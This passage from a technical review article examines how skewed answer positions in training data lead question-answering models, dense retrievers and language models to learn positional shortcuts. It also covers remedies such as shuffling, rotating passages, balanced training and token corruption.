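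Equal scores are also an imperfect sign that a shortcut is gone. If a passage mentions only one date, a "when" question about it may be easier even for a reader that doesn't rely on type matching, so the scores for type matching might never become equal. The table therefore doesn't prove that word and type matching can't be removed this way. The practical lesson is clearer for position. A few counterexamples may not be enough, but a dataset with plenty of them doesn't need an exotic debiasing method, although raising their share above 70% made the model worse on first-sentence answers.

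### Are the skewed sets too artificial?

Ordinary datasets don't put every answer in the first sentence. In SQuAD's training set, about 32% of the answers are in the first sentence, 24% in the second, 18% in the third, 12% in the fourth and 14% later. About 68% of the training examples therefore contradict the first-sentence shortcut, which is very close to the balance point that Shinoda and colleagues found with a smaller set.

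BERT trained on all of SQuAD showed no sign of the shortcut, with an F1 of 88.7 for first-sentence answers and 88.6 for the rest. Learned-Mixin had almost nothing to correct, and the overall score went from 88.6 to 88.4 when it was applied. The skewed experiments show what a model can learn from an extreme positional regularity, so they aren't evidence that question-answering models usually have this fault.

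Ko and colleagues reply that they want models to learn to read even in extreme cases. This is a good reason to develop remedies, but it doesn't show that such cases are common. It would help more to know how strong a skew has to be before it does noticeable harm.

In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measured models' reliance on shortcuts without building skewed datasets. They split SQuAD's test questions into two groups by a feature, such as which sentence contains the answer, and compared a model's scores on each group. To be cautious, they counted only the gap between the groups' 95% confidence intervals. Because one group may be harder for everyone, they also made the same comparison for people, using the dataset's multiple human annotations. Of the seven features they tested, only answer length considerably affected people's scores.

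In one study, models trained on other datasets often relied on the same features to a comparable degree. Testing for a shortcut by switching to another dataset is therefore risky, because the second dataset may share the regularity. For example, one method meant to reduce reliance on the distance between the answer and the question's words raised F1 on three other datasets by an average of 2.8 points, even though the measured reliance rose by 1.1 points.

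### Language models that write their answers

Current language models write an answer in words instead of marking its position in the text, and developers seldom train them on a set with every answer in one place. Ko and colleagues expected such models to suffer less from position bias but did not test any. Early evidence from Mikula and colleagues is mixed, and it is averaged over all the features they studied, so it doesn't isolate answer position. Flan-T5, which had trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, was affected only slightly more than humans. T0, which had also trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, was affected more than the models trained on SQuAD alone.

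Skewed training can still happen by accident. Many systems search for relevant passages and give them to a language model with the best match first. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) noticed in *KVLink* that training data made this way usually has the answer near the front. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from 2024, on such data, then tested it on questions with ten passages each, placing the passage with the answer at each of the ten positions. Accuracy dropped substantially as that passage moved back.

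This case is more realistic than the SQuAD experiments because the skew came unplanned from an ordinary search tool, but it is less conclusive about the cause. The model may have favoured early passages before fine-tuning, and it processed each passage separately to save computation, which most language models don't do. Running the same test on a copy trained on shuffled passages would show how much of the drop came from the order of the training data. Yang and colleagues shuffled the passages when they trained their own system, and *OpenDecoder* (2026) also recommends shuffling to reduce position bias.

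Position bias may be much smaller in larger models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that models which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering do almost equally well wherever the information is. These results don't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned one of these models on heavily skewed data. Researchers have run that experiment on search tools, and *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that performance peaks near whichever position the fine-tuning data emphasised.

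## Search models trained on documents with early answers

A question-answering model that takes its answer from the wrong part of a text gives a wrong answer, which a user may notice. A search tool that has learned that answers come early may rank a document low because the answer is on its third page, and the user never sees the document.

### How a dense retriever compares texts

Many search tools now use *dense retrieval*. A neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. When a query arrives, the network turns it into a vector too, and the tool returns the documents whose vectors are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The search is fast because the tool has already computed and stored the document vectors. But each vector has to represent a whole document before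 the query is known, so some of the content gets lost.

What gets lost depends on training, which is usually *contrastive*. The network learns from pairs of a query and a document that answers it. In a batch of 256 pairs, each query has one right document and 255 wrong ones, which belong to the other queries. A common loss, called InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the query and the right document, the sum covers all 256 documents, and τ is a constant such as 0.05. If all the documents are equally similar to the query, the loss is ln 256, or 5.55 nats. With τ = 0.05, the loss falls to 3.57 if the right document's similarity is 0.1 higher than that of every other document, and to 0.49 if it is 0.3 higher.

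A positional shortcut works differently in search models than in question answering. The early position of answers indicates which part of each document to keep in the vector, but not which document is right, because every document has a beginning. If every training query is about the opening, training doesn't penalize a network that encodes only the opening.

Researchers usually score the results with *nDCG@10*, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. When a query has one relevant document, at rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), or 0 if the document isn't in the top ten. Rank 1 scores 1, rank 2 scores 0.63 and rank 10 scores 0.29. With several relevant documents, the score is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum.

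### Early answers in MS MARCO

Much of the training data for search models comes from MS MARCO, a collection of questions from the logs of the Bing search engine. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) found that answers were strongly concentrated near the start of MS MARCO's short passages but spread much more evenly in SQuAD.

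The skew may come partly from MS MARCO's annotators. They saw each question with about ten candidate passages, which may have led them to pick passages with early answers. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators who saw one passage at a time selected answers evenly across it.

To remove the skew, Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts, so the answer could be anywhere in the passage. They trained one copy of each of three models on the original passages and another on the rotated ones, then tested every copy on both kinds. The models re-rank candidates from a simpler search tool. BERT-CAT processes the query and passage together, BERT-DOT compares separate vectors for the query and passage as a dense retriever does, and TK is a small transformer that compares individual words. The scores are nDCG@10.

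| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, rotated test | Rotated training, original test | Rotated training, rotated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-CAT | 0.432 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| BERT-DOT | 0.373 | 0.329 | 0.362 | 0.364 |
| TK | 0.371 | 0.307 | 0.356 | 0.355 |

All three models lost accuracy on rotated passages unless they had trained on such passages. Rotation also breaks a passage in the middle of a sentence, which could make it harder to understand, but this probably explains little of the drop. When the researchers trained and tested the same models on SQuAD, rotating the test passages changed the scores by less than 0.01.

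On the original test set, the models with the positional shortcut scored 0.011 to 0.016 higher than those without it. A developer who used only that test set would conclude that rotation had made the models slightly worse.

Rotation also changed the vectors inside TK. Hofstätter and colleagues measured the average drop in similarity between two occurrences of the same word when they are at different positions. The drop was 0.176 after training on the original passages and 0.021 after training on the rotated ones. So a word's vector depended much more on its position after the original training.

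### Long documents with a late answer

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park summarise measurements from 2025 showing that dense retrievers lost accuracy when the relevant text came late in a document. So did ColBERT-style models, which keep a vector for each word instead of one for the whole document. BM25 and *cross-encoders* held up well. BM25 is an older formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and ignores their order, while a cross-encoder processes the query and document together.

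Cross-encoders can also learn a positional shortcut. One cross-encoder, BERT-CAT, lost 0.037 on rotated passages. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) found that the losses can be much larger on long documents (*Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*).

Researchers compared more than 20 models, mostly cross-encoders, with a baseline called FirstP. FirstP applies the same kind of model to only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a document. On standard collections, none of the models that could read more of the document beat FirstP by more than about 5% on average. Either these models couldn't use the later text, or the later text rarely mattered.

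The positions of the relevant passages supported the second explanation. In MS MARCO's full documents, 85.9% of the relevant passages began within the first 477 tokens, though the average document has about 1,400. The researchers could match only about 85% of the passages to their documents, but the share of passages starting that early was similar, at 83.8%, in a separate collection where people marked the relevant text by hand.

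FarRelevant is a collection of artificial documents, assembled from randomly chosen MS MARCO passages to test whether the models could use later text. Each relevant document had one relevant passage, which always began after the first 512 tokens. The scores below are *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the relevant document, so a document in fourth place contributes 0.25.

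| Ranking method | Trained on MS MARCO only | After further training on FarRelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of the top 100 candidates | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Order from the initial search | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| BERT on the first 512 tokens | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| MaxP: score each chunk separately, keep the highest | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Neural Model 1: combine the chunks with a small network | 0.085 | 0.396 |
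| MOSAIC: process the document as a whole | 0.120 | 0.397 |
| Longformer: process the document as a whole | 0.233 | 0.399 |

Two other models that process the whole document, JINA and TinyLLAMA, scored only 0.069 and 0.078 before the further training. Leaving the candidates in their initial order would have worked much better. FirstP did worse than random ordering, probably because it favoured wrong documents whose openings resembled the query.

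After further training on 50,000 FarRelevant queries, the models in the three lowest rows of the table overtook MaxP. So these models could use late text, but their training on MS MARCO hadn't taught them to do it reliably. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because documents made of unrelated passages are unusual, and some of the gain may come from getting used to them. The relevant passage was also never at the start of the new training documents, so the models may have learned the opposite positional shortcut, ignoring openings. Testing the retrained models on ordinary MS MARCO documents would help check this.

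In a later version of the study, *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2025) also tested RankGPT, which prompts a commercial language model from OpenAI or Anthropic to put documents in order. It too did about as well as random ordering on FarRelevant. They suggest that models like these have overfitted to early answers. That is hard to check for commercial models because their full training data isn't public, and newer models may do better.

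### Training the same model on different positions

In all these studies, the training data was already skewed towards early answers. A model trained on MS MARCO may favour openings because of that data, its architecture or its earlier training on general text. Yu and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing where the relevant text appeared in the training data and keeping everything else as similar as they could.

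Yu and colleagues took Wikipedia articles of 256 to 8,192 characters and divided each into three equal parts. For each part, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a search query that only that part could answer. Some queries didn't meet this requirement, so three cross-encoders scored each query against each part separately. The researchers kept a query only if all three scored the intended part at least 0.3 higher than either of the others. About 481,000 of 2.9 million queries passed. In a check with a language model as the judge, 90.4% of the passing queries had an answer only in the intended part.

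The generator wrote queries for all three parts of each article, but 70% of the queries that passed the filter were about the beginning. The share was 46% with the weakest version of the filter, which only required the intended part to rank first. A team that filters its training data for quality without counting how many queries target each part could therefore skew the set by accident.

Yu and colleagues corrected this by sampling four training sets of about 41,000 queries each, with the same mix of document lengths. One set had only queries about the beginnings of documents, one only about the middles and one only about the ends. The fourth had equal numbers of each. They trained eight language models on each set, for 32 runs in all. The models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters and came from families including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen3. None had previously been trained for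 search.

In all eight models, accuracy was highest near the position that the training set emphasised. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, scored 0.672 on early evidence after training on beginnings and 0.415 after training on ends. On late evidence, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. These scores come from SQuAD questions grouped by how many characters into the passage the answer starts. The table's figures differ slightly because they are averages for the same model over three repetitions with newly drawn training sets.

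| Training queries about | 0–100 characters | 200–300 | 400–500 | Over 500 | Mean of all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginnings | 0.688 | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.399 | 0.549 |
| Middles | 0.549 | 0.717 | 0.636 | 0.514 | 0.628 |
| Ends | 0.402 | 0.497 | 0.663 | 0.704 | 0.547 |
| All parts equally | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.648 |

Each skewed model did better than the balanced one at its own position, so a user who knows where the answers will be would get better results from the matching skewed model. But the skewed models lost much more at other positions than they gained at their own. The pattern was the same on longer web documents, where ModernBERT-large scored 0.778 on early evidence after training on documents with answers at the beginning and 0.475 after training on documents with answers at the end.

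### The position sensitivity index

To summarise how unevenly a model performs, Yu and colleagues use the *position sensitivity index*, or PSI:

PSI = 1 − (lowest score at any position ÷ highest score at any position)

PSI is 0 for a model that scores equally at every position and 0.5 for one whose worst score is half its best. After training on documents with early answers, Qwen3-0.6B scored between 0.407 and 0.672 on SQuAD, a PSI of about 0.39. After balanced training, its PSI was 0.068.

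Balanced training reduced the PSI by 56% to 87% across the models and test sets, compared with the most uneven skewed version of each model. Compared with the least uneven skewed version, which was often the one trained on documents with answers in the middle, the reduction was 23% to 76%. Neither comparison measures how much balanced data would improve an existing search tool, whose training data is probably less extreme than any of the three skewed sets.

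PSI is useful only alongside the average score, because even a poor retriever that scores 0.04 everywhere has a PSI of 0. On SQuAD, the balanced version had the highest average score for five of the eight models and was within 0.007 of the highest for the other three.

The index also depends on only two of the scores, which can differ for reasons other than position. An answer can start after 500 characters only in a passage longer than that, so the last group in the table has longer passages than the first. Long passages may be harder to retrieve wherever the answer is. *PosIR* (2026) is a test collection designed to avoid this problem. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) explains that PosIR groups documents by length and compares positions only within each group. On four subject areas from that collection, balanced training again gave the lowest PSI for all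 three models that could process long documents, though Qwen3-0.6B's was still 0.261.

### Moving the evidence

The results so far compare different questions at different positions. To test position more directly, Yu and colleagues took queries and documents from MS MARCO, moved the relevant text to ten places within each document, and measured the cosine similarity between the query and each version.

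When ModernBERT-base was trained on documents with early answers, similarity was highest with the evidence in first place, 0.0215 above the lowest value. After training on documents with late answers, it was highest with the evidence in ninth place. Balanced training reduced the difference between the highest and lowest values to 0.0019. The training loss divides similarities by 0.05, so a difference of 0.0215 multiplies a document's odds against any one competitor by about 1.5.

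Only five of the eight models followed the training position this closely. GPT-2 peaked at the last position whichever single position it was trained on. BERT peaked near the middle when trained on documents with answers at the end, and a version of TinyLlama trained on answers in the middle peaked at the start. Fine-tuning changed the rankings of all eight models in the expected direction, but in some models the vectors retained part of an earlier positional bias.

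Another test divided documents into five parts and reversed their order. For the copy of Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings, the score rose from 0.352 to 0.589 on queries whose evidence moved from near the end to the front, and fell from 0.475 to 0.353 on queries whose evidence moved from the front to the back. On the latter queries, the copy trained on ends improved from 0.254 to 0.680.

Reversal evidently changes more than position, though. It raised the balanced Qwen3 model's scores on both groups, from 0.409 to 0.581 and from 0.469 to 0.620. A preference for one end of the document can't explain both gains. The reversed order may have suited this model because it takes its vector from the last token.

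The most careful test separates a passage's position from its role in the article. The opening of a Wikipedia article usually defines the subject, so a model that favours openings may be responding to definitions rather than position. Yu and colleagues moved the same third of an article to the beginning, middle and end, with the other two thirds around it. They did this for evidence from each original third, which gave nine combinations of original role and new position.

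For the skewed versions of ModernBERT-base and Qwen3-0.6B, the new position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation among the nine average scores, and moving the evidence changed the average score by up to 0.377. For the balanced versions, position accounted for at most 2.1% of the variation, and moving the evidence changed the average score by less than 0.01. Original role still explained 28% of the variation in the Qwen3 model trained on beginnings, so that model had also learned something about what openings contain.

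### Synthetic queries and extreme training sets

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the training queries and may have phrased questions about beginnings differently from questions about endings, so a model could learn from the wording. Two results make this less likely to be the main explanation. After training only on English, Qwen3-0.6B showed the same preferences in six other languages, and also on 66,639 Korean questions written by people. On the Korean questions, it scored 0.639 for the earliest answers and 0.300 for the latest after training on beginnings, compared with 0.351 and 0.604 after training on endings.

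A more serious limit is that each training set either has every query at one position, as in the question-answering experiments with first-sentence answers, or spreads queries evenly across positions. MS MARCO has a strong but incomplete skew, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm a skew of that size would do. Intermediate mixes, such as one with 60% of queries at the beginning, would be easy to add, since training all 32 versions took only about six hours on eight graphics processors.

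The models were also small, and Yu and colleagues trained them without *hard negatives*, which are wrong documents chosen because they resemble the right one. Many developers use hard negatives, which could change how much a model gains from using the whole document. Boytsov and colleagues had only limited success when they tried to remove positional skew from the training data of long-document rankers. So the large improvements from balanced training may not carry over to every kind of search model.

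The effects carried over to a system that answers questions from search results. Yu and colleagues had a larger language model answer questions using the top document retrieved by each version of Qwen3-0.6B. With the retriever trained on early answers, average F1 fell from 52.3% for the earliest evidence to 28.9% for the latest. With the balanced retriever, it stayed between 45.4% and 50.7%. When the retriever found the wrong document, the language model did worse than it did on the same questions with no document. A positional shortcut in the search tool can therefore make a system's answers worse even if the model that writes them has no position bias.

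### Test sets that reward the shortcut

The balanced models scored higher on tests that gave each position similar weight, but the models trained on beginnings scored higher on three ordinary test sets from BEIR, a widely used group of retrieval tests. The scores below are averages over all eight models.

| Test set | Where the evidence tends to be | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Balanced training |
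|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Mostly near the beginning | 0.491 | 0.164 | 0.156 | 0.357 |
| HotpotQA | Mostly near the beginning | 0.338 | 0.192 | 0.165 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | More spread out | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.393 |
| Average | | 0.393 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.345 |

A developer choosing by average score would pick training on beginnings, which scores 0.393, over balanced training, which scores 0.345. That lead comes entirely from the two datasets whose evidence is mostly early, and balanced training scores higher on SciFact.

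Position may not explain the whole lead. FEVER and HotpotQA are based on Wikipedia, and their questions may share subjects and wording with the training queries about article openings. If so, training on beginnings would help models with the content of the questions as well as the position of the evidence. Moving the evidence within the FEVER documents would separate the two effects, as it did in Yu and colleagues' own data.

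The size of the lead also varied by model. BERT averaged 0.334 after training on beginnings and 0.229 after balanced training. Qwen3-0.6B, which scored highest of the eight models, averaged 0.564 and 0.561. A more capable model may encode the opening well without losing the rest of the document, though one model is weak evidence.

The problem probably extends beyond these two test sets. Boytsov and colleagues found a skew toward early answers in six BEIR collections and in all four of the long-document collections they examined. Scores on such collections are a fair guide to how well a search tool will serve people who mostly ask about the openings of documents, but a poor guide for someone who searches contracts or medical records for a detail on page nine.

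### Explanations from architecture

Some researchers explain the preference for openings by how the network builds a document's vector. Many models take the vector from a single *pooling token*, often a special marker at the start, which gathers information from the other words through attention. If this token attends mainly to early words, the vector mostly describes the opening. According to Yu and colleagues, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) link the preference to this attention pattern.

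*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* points out that this earlier work measured how evenly the vectors represent a document, not whether a search returns the right documents. The two can differ, as they did for GPT-2 in the moved-evidence test.

The attention and training-data explanations for the shortcut can both be true. Training partly determines attention weights, so a pooling token may attend to early words because the training queries were about them. The model would then have learned the shortcut from the skewed data and would carry it out through its attention pattern.

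Yu and colleagues trained ModernBERT-base with four ways of building the document vector, including averaging over all the words instead of using a pooling token. Each time, the model favoured the position where answers usually appeared in its training data. Before any training for search, Qwen3-0.6B's vector depended mostly on the end of the document. Removing the last third changed the vector by 0.102 on their measure, compared with 0.014 for the first third. Training on about 41,000 examples with answers near the beginning reversed this tendency. Removing the last third then changed the vector by 0.029, compared with 0.257 for the first third.

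A model still needs an architecture that gives it position information before it can favour a position. When Yu and colleagues removed BERT's position information and retrained it, the preferences for beginnings and ends almost disappeared, while its average scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.47. But access to position information doesn't determine which position a model will favour. Yu and colleagues also report that *PosIR* found no correlation between existing retrievers' sensitivity to position and their size, vector length, attention type or pooling method.

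This evidence does not prove that training data caused the preference for openings in the search models people use today. Yu and colleagues showed that skewed data can produce this preference and that balanced data can largely prevent it, but they used small models with no earlier training for search. They cite a 2024 study in which the preference appeared during contrastive training without human labels and grew stronger after training on MS MARCO. Balancing MS MARCO alone might therefore leave some of the preference in place. To find out how much, a developer could retrain an existing retriever from the same starting point, balancing the answer positions in the first stage, the second stage or both.

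## Facts learned from documents that always state them in the same order

The search models in the previous section compared a query with stored documents. A language model answering from memory must instead rely on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to recall facts about a film or a person. If the training documents always state a set of facts in the same order, the model may recite the documents perfectly and still fail a direct question about the later facts. This problem differs from overlooking a fact in the middle of a long prompt, where the text is still available.

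### A film entry with four facts

In *Where is the answer?*, Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a Wikipedia article on a film called *The Tenant*. A shortened version, under the title "The Tenant (2023 film)", could read:

1. It is a drama directed by Sushrut Jain.
2. It stars Shamita Shetty.
3. Its producer is Mad Coolie Productions.
4. Its release date is 10 February 2023.

During training, a language model predicts each word from all the words before it. When it predicts a film's release date, it can use the title as a cue, but also the names of the director, the star and the producer. If the entry never changes, the names predict the date as well as the title does, so the training loss doesn't favor the title. The model may learn only that this date follows these three names. A user who asks when *The Tenant* came out gives only the title, so the model may fail to recall the date.

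To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose each fact has 1,000 possible answers. Training ends when the right answer's logit, the score that softmax converts into a probability, is 10 higher than every other answer's. Suppose also that the title and the earlier facts contribute equally to that lead.

| Fact | Cues before it | Lead from the title alone | Probability when reciting | Probability when asked directly |
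|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | 10 | 96% | 96% |
| Star | 2 | 5 | 96% | 13% |
| Producer | 3 | 3.3 | 96% | 2.7% |
| Release date | 4 | 2.5 | 96% | 1.2% |

Real networks won't weight the cues this evenly, but the example shows why recall might fall steeply after the first fact and only a little after that. It also shows why varying the order should help. If some copies of the entry put the release date straight after the title, the title is the only cue, so training has to raise its contribution until the title alone is enough to produce the date.

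The model in this example uses the preceding text as its shortcut, whereas the summarisers and search models used position directly. A fixed order creates this shortcut by putting the same text before a fact every time.

### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested the effect of a fixed order using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city, in that order. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half.

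With one biography per person, the models answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly, even though they got the first word of each fact right more than 99% of the time when reciting the biographies. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the data didn't solve the problem. The models answered 33% of the birth date questions correctly, and the birth date was the only fact that came directly after the name. They averaged about 5% on the other five facts.

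Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the wording and the order separately.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

In the second row, each person's biography has its own random order, but each person's employer still follows one particular set of sentences, and the birth date no longer reliably comes right after the name. A count of positions would find no regularity in the dataset, because every kind of fact is spread evenly over the six places. Detecting this problem requires counting how many different texts precede the same fact about the same person.

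### Where a fact becomes readable

Allen-Zhu and Li tested what the models had linked each fact to by using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the network's internal state. They placed a probe just before each of the six facts in a biography. In models trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time at the earlier positions, which is close to guessing, but nearly 100% of the time just before the employer's name. In models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly at the first position, before the biography had stated any of them.

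The paper describes the first pattern as a flawed logic, in which someone with this birthday who attended this university must work for this company. Another dataset supports this interpretation. It presented facts in pairs with a fixed order, such as the university before the field of study, but shuffled the order of the pairs. Probes predicted the field of study much more accurately once the university had appeared.

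A probe shows what a separate classifier can extract, which may differ from what the model uses. Here the two agreed fairly well, since the model's accuracy on the questions closely followed the accuracy of another probe whose only input was the person's name.

A model can also become able to retrieve a fact without any change to the document that states it. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about only the added people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the extra biographies with general text did not have this effect. Mixing the practice questions into the training data from the start also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on people with one fixed biography and no practice questions.

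These results leave it unclear whether a large language model would have the same trouble with a new document. Its earlier training includes many varied descriptions of people and films, which might have the same effect as the extra biographies.

### Film articles from Wikipedia

Saito and colleagues found this problem in existing language models. They fine-tuned several models on the opening summaries of 2,385 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, mixed with questions about 1,785 of those films. They then tested the models with questions about 500 of the remaining films. Another language model wrote each question from a single sentence, so the researchers knew where in the article the answer appeared.

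The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model. The last two rows show results for remedies.

| Training | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Sentences shuffled | 51.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
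| Some earlier words corrupted | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 | 30.4 |

As in the invented example, accuracy drops sharply after the first sentence and then stays roughly level. The 70-billion-parameter version was more accurate at every position, but its accuracy still fell from 65.3% for the first sentence to 27.2% for the second.

Part of this drop comes from differences in content. The first sentence of a film article tends to state something simple, such as the director, while a later one may summarise what critics thought, which is harder to reproduce word for word. To separate the effects of content and position, Saito and colleagues swapped the first sentence of every article with a later one, retrained the models and asked the same questions about the moved sentence. All the models did worse when that sentence came later. A second dataset listed five languages for each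 invented person, so that the facts differed only in their place on the list, and accuracy again fell after the first language.

Moving later sentences to the front of each article gives an idea of how much position contributes. For Mistral 7B, another small model, the move raised accuracy on the third sentence from 27.2% to 38.6% and on the fifth from 22.4% to 37.2%. The model scored 67.6% on sentences that originally came first, so the move closed only between a quarter and a third of the gap. The rest is probably because questions about the later sentences are harder. These figures come from single training runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

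More of the practice questions were about first sentences than about any other sentence, which was another possible cause. Showing the rarer kinds of question more often raised the average only slightly, from 14.9% to 15.6%.

### Perfect recitation and failed recall

The models had memorised the articles almost completely. Their *perplexity*, the exponential of the average log loss per token, was close to 1.00 on the training documents, meaning they gave almost every next token a probability near 100%. Researchers call the combination of low perplexity and poor answers the *perplexity curse*.

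The low figure is misleading because it is measured with all the earlier sentences in context. Saito and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the moved sentence without the sentences before it. The later the sentence had appeared in the training articles, the higher its perplexity, and the rise was steepest after ordinary training. A developer who wants to know whether a model can recall a fact should therefore measure the model's loss on the fact given only its subject, or ask the model questions about it.

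Training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. Doubling the number of steps improved Llama 2 mainly on facts in first sentences, although Zephyr, a model based on Mistral, also improved on facts in later ones.

### Corrupting the earlier words

The best single remedy in the table replaces 20% of the tokens in the training document with random ones, while the model still has to predict the original next token. In the film entry, a producer's name of four tokens would stay intact only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The title always stays intact, so it becomes a more reliable cue for the release date than any of the names.

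This raised the average for every model that Saito and colleagues tried, including the largest Llama 2, which went from 31.7% to 46.2%. The small Llama 2 averaged 30.4% with the full method, and still averaged 29.3% when they showed it the corrupted words but didn't train it to predict the originals at those places. The benefit therefore comes mostly from making the earlier text unreliable, as the explanation predicts. Corrupting the practice questions as well lowered the average to 24.4%, perhaps because users' questions are not corrupted.

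Shuffling addresses the mechanism more directly, but it did less well alone, perhaps for the reasons that led Ko and colleagues to reject it for reading comprehension. A combination of shuffling, corrupted words and randomly blocked attention reached 36.0%. Under more lenient grading by ChatGPT, the best model answering from memory still got only 50.8% right, while the small Llama 2 got 90.6% right when given the article.

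Rewriting has produced mixed results outside the invented biographies. Four ChatGPT rewrites of each film article raised the small Llama 2's average accuracy from 14.9% to 21.9%, but its accuracy on the sixth and later sentences rose only from 10.7% to 13.2%. Saito and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT mostly kept the sentences in order, although they had asked it to vary them. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases lowered recall at every position. They suspect that the rewrites introduced noise, or that they reinforced the reliance on context because their meaning was unchanged. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of later facts but lowered recall of early ones, probably because pronouns such as "he" and "it" no longer had anything to refer to.

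A more drastic option is to stop predicting words only from left to right. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden words from the text on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they benefit from far more repetitions of the same data than ordinary language models do, partly because they learn to predict words in different orders. But filling in hidden words doesn't guarantee that a model links a fact to its subject. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model this way, and it did poorly at recalling people's birth cities. When "Bellevue" is hidden, the neighbouring "WA" is a better clue than the person's name.

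A related failure is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't produce A when given B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a one-layer diffusion model, learning one direction strengthens evidence that the other can reuse. Experiments in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggest that the two directions share less. Hiding words during training helped models answer reversed questions only if they had been trained to predict A itself, and the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

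### Missing facts or wrong cues

When a model fails to give the release date of *The Tenant*, the date may be missing from its weights, or the weights may contain it but link it to the names that preceded it in the training text. Zhou and colleagues tested this in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after inserting new facts by training on short texts. Scores for word overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56% for facts late in a text. The researchers then put the original preceding text before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the right answer recovered almost completely, as expected if the model had stored the facts but linked them to the preceding text.

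They also prove that a single training step can produce this failure in a simplified transformer. Nearly all the attention goes to one relevant word and one incidental word, and the update links the answer to the mixture of the two. The model therefore answers correctly when both words are present but gives its old answer when the incidental word is missing.

However, restoring the context might also help a model that had never learned the fact. The names of an Indian director and star make an Indian production company more likely, whether or not the model has learned which company it was. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. Before the model was trained on a text, its loss was already lower for later facts, though all of them were new to it. The pattern persisted when the researchers shuffled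 the sentences, so the later facts weren't simply easier. They conclude that the model learns later facts too weakly because the context makes them easier to predict.

In the film entry, suppose the director and star raise the initial probability of the right producer from 1% to 20%. The loss falls from 4.61 to 1.61 nats, even though the model hasn't yet learned anything about *The Tenant*. But the training signal is proportional to 1 minus the probability, which falls only from 0.99 to 0.80. Weak learning would therefore matter most for facts that the context makes very likely.

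Wu and colleagues propose making the context less useful by randomly shifting the position numbers of earlier sentences during training. Across 30 comparisons, this raised the score for individual facts by an average of 4.4 points. In one typical case, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning could recite 99.9% of a passage but scored only 23.2 on questions about single facts. Shifting the positions raised that score to 26.8. The gains were about as large for facts in the middle of a passage as for the last ones, though one might expect the last facts to gain most if the context hides more of the difficulty as it grows.

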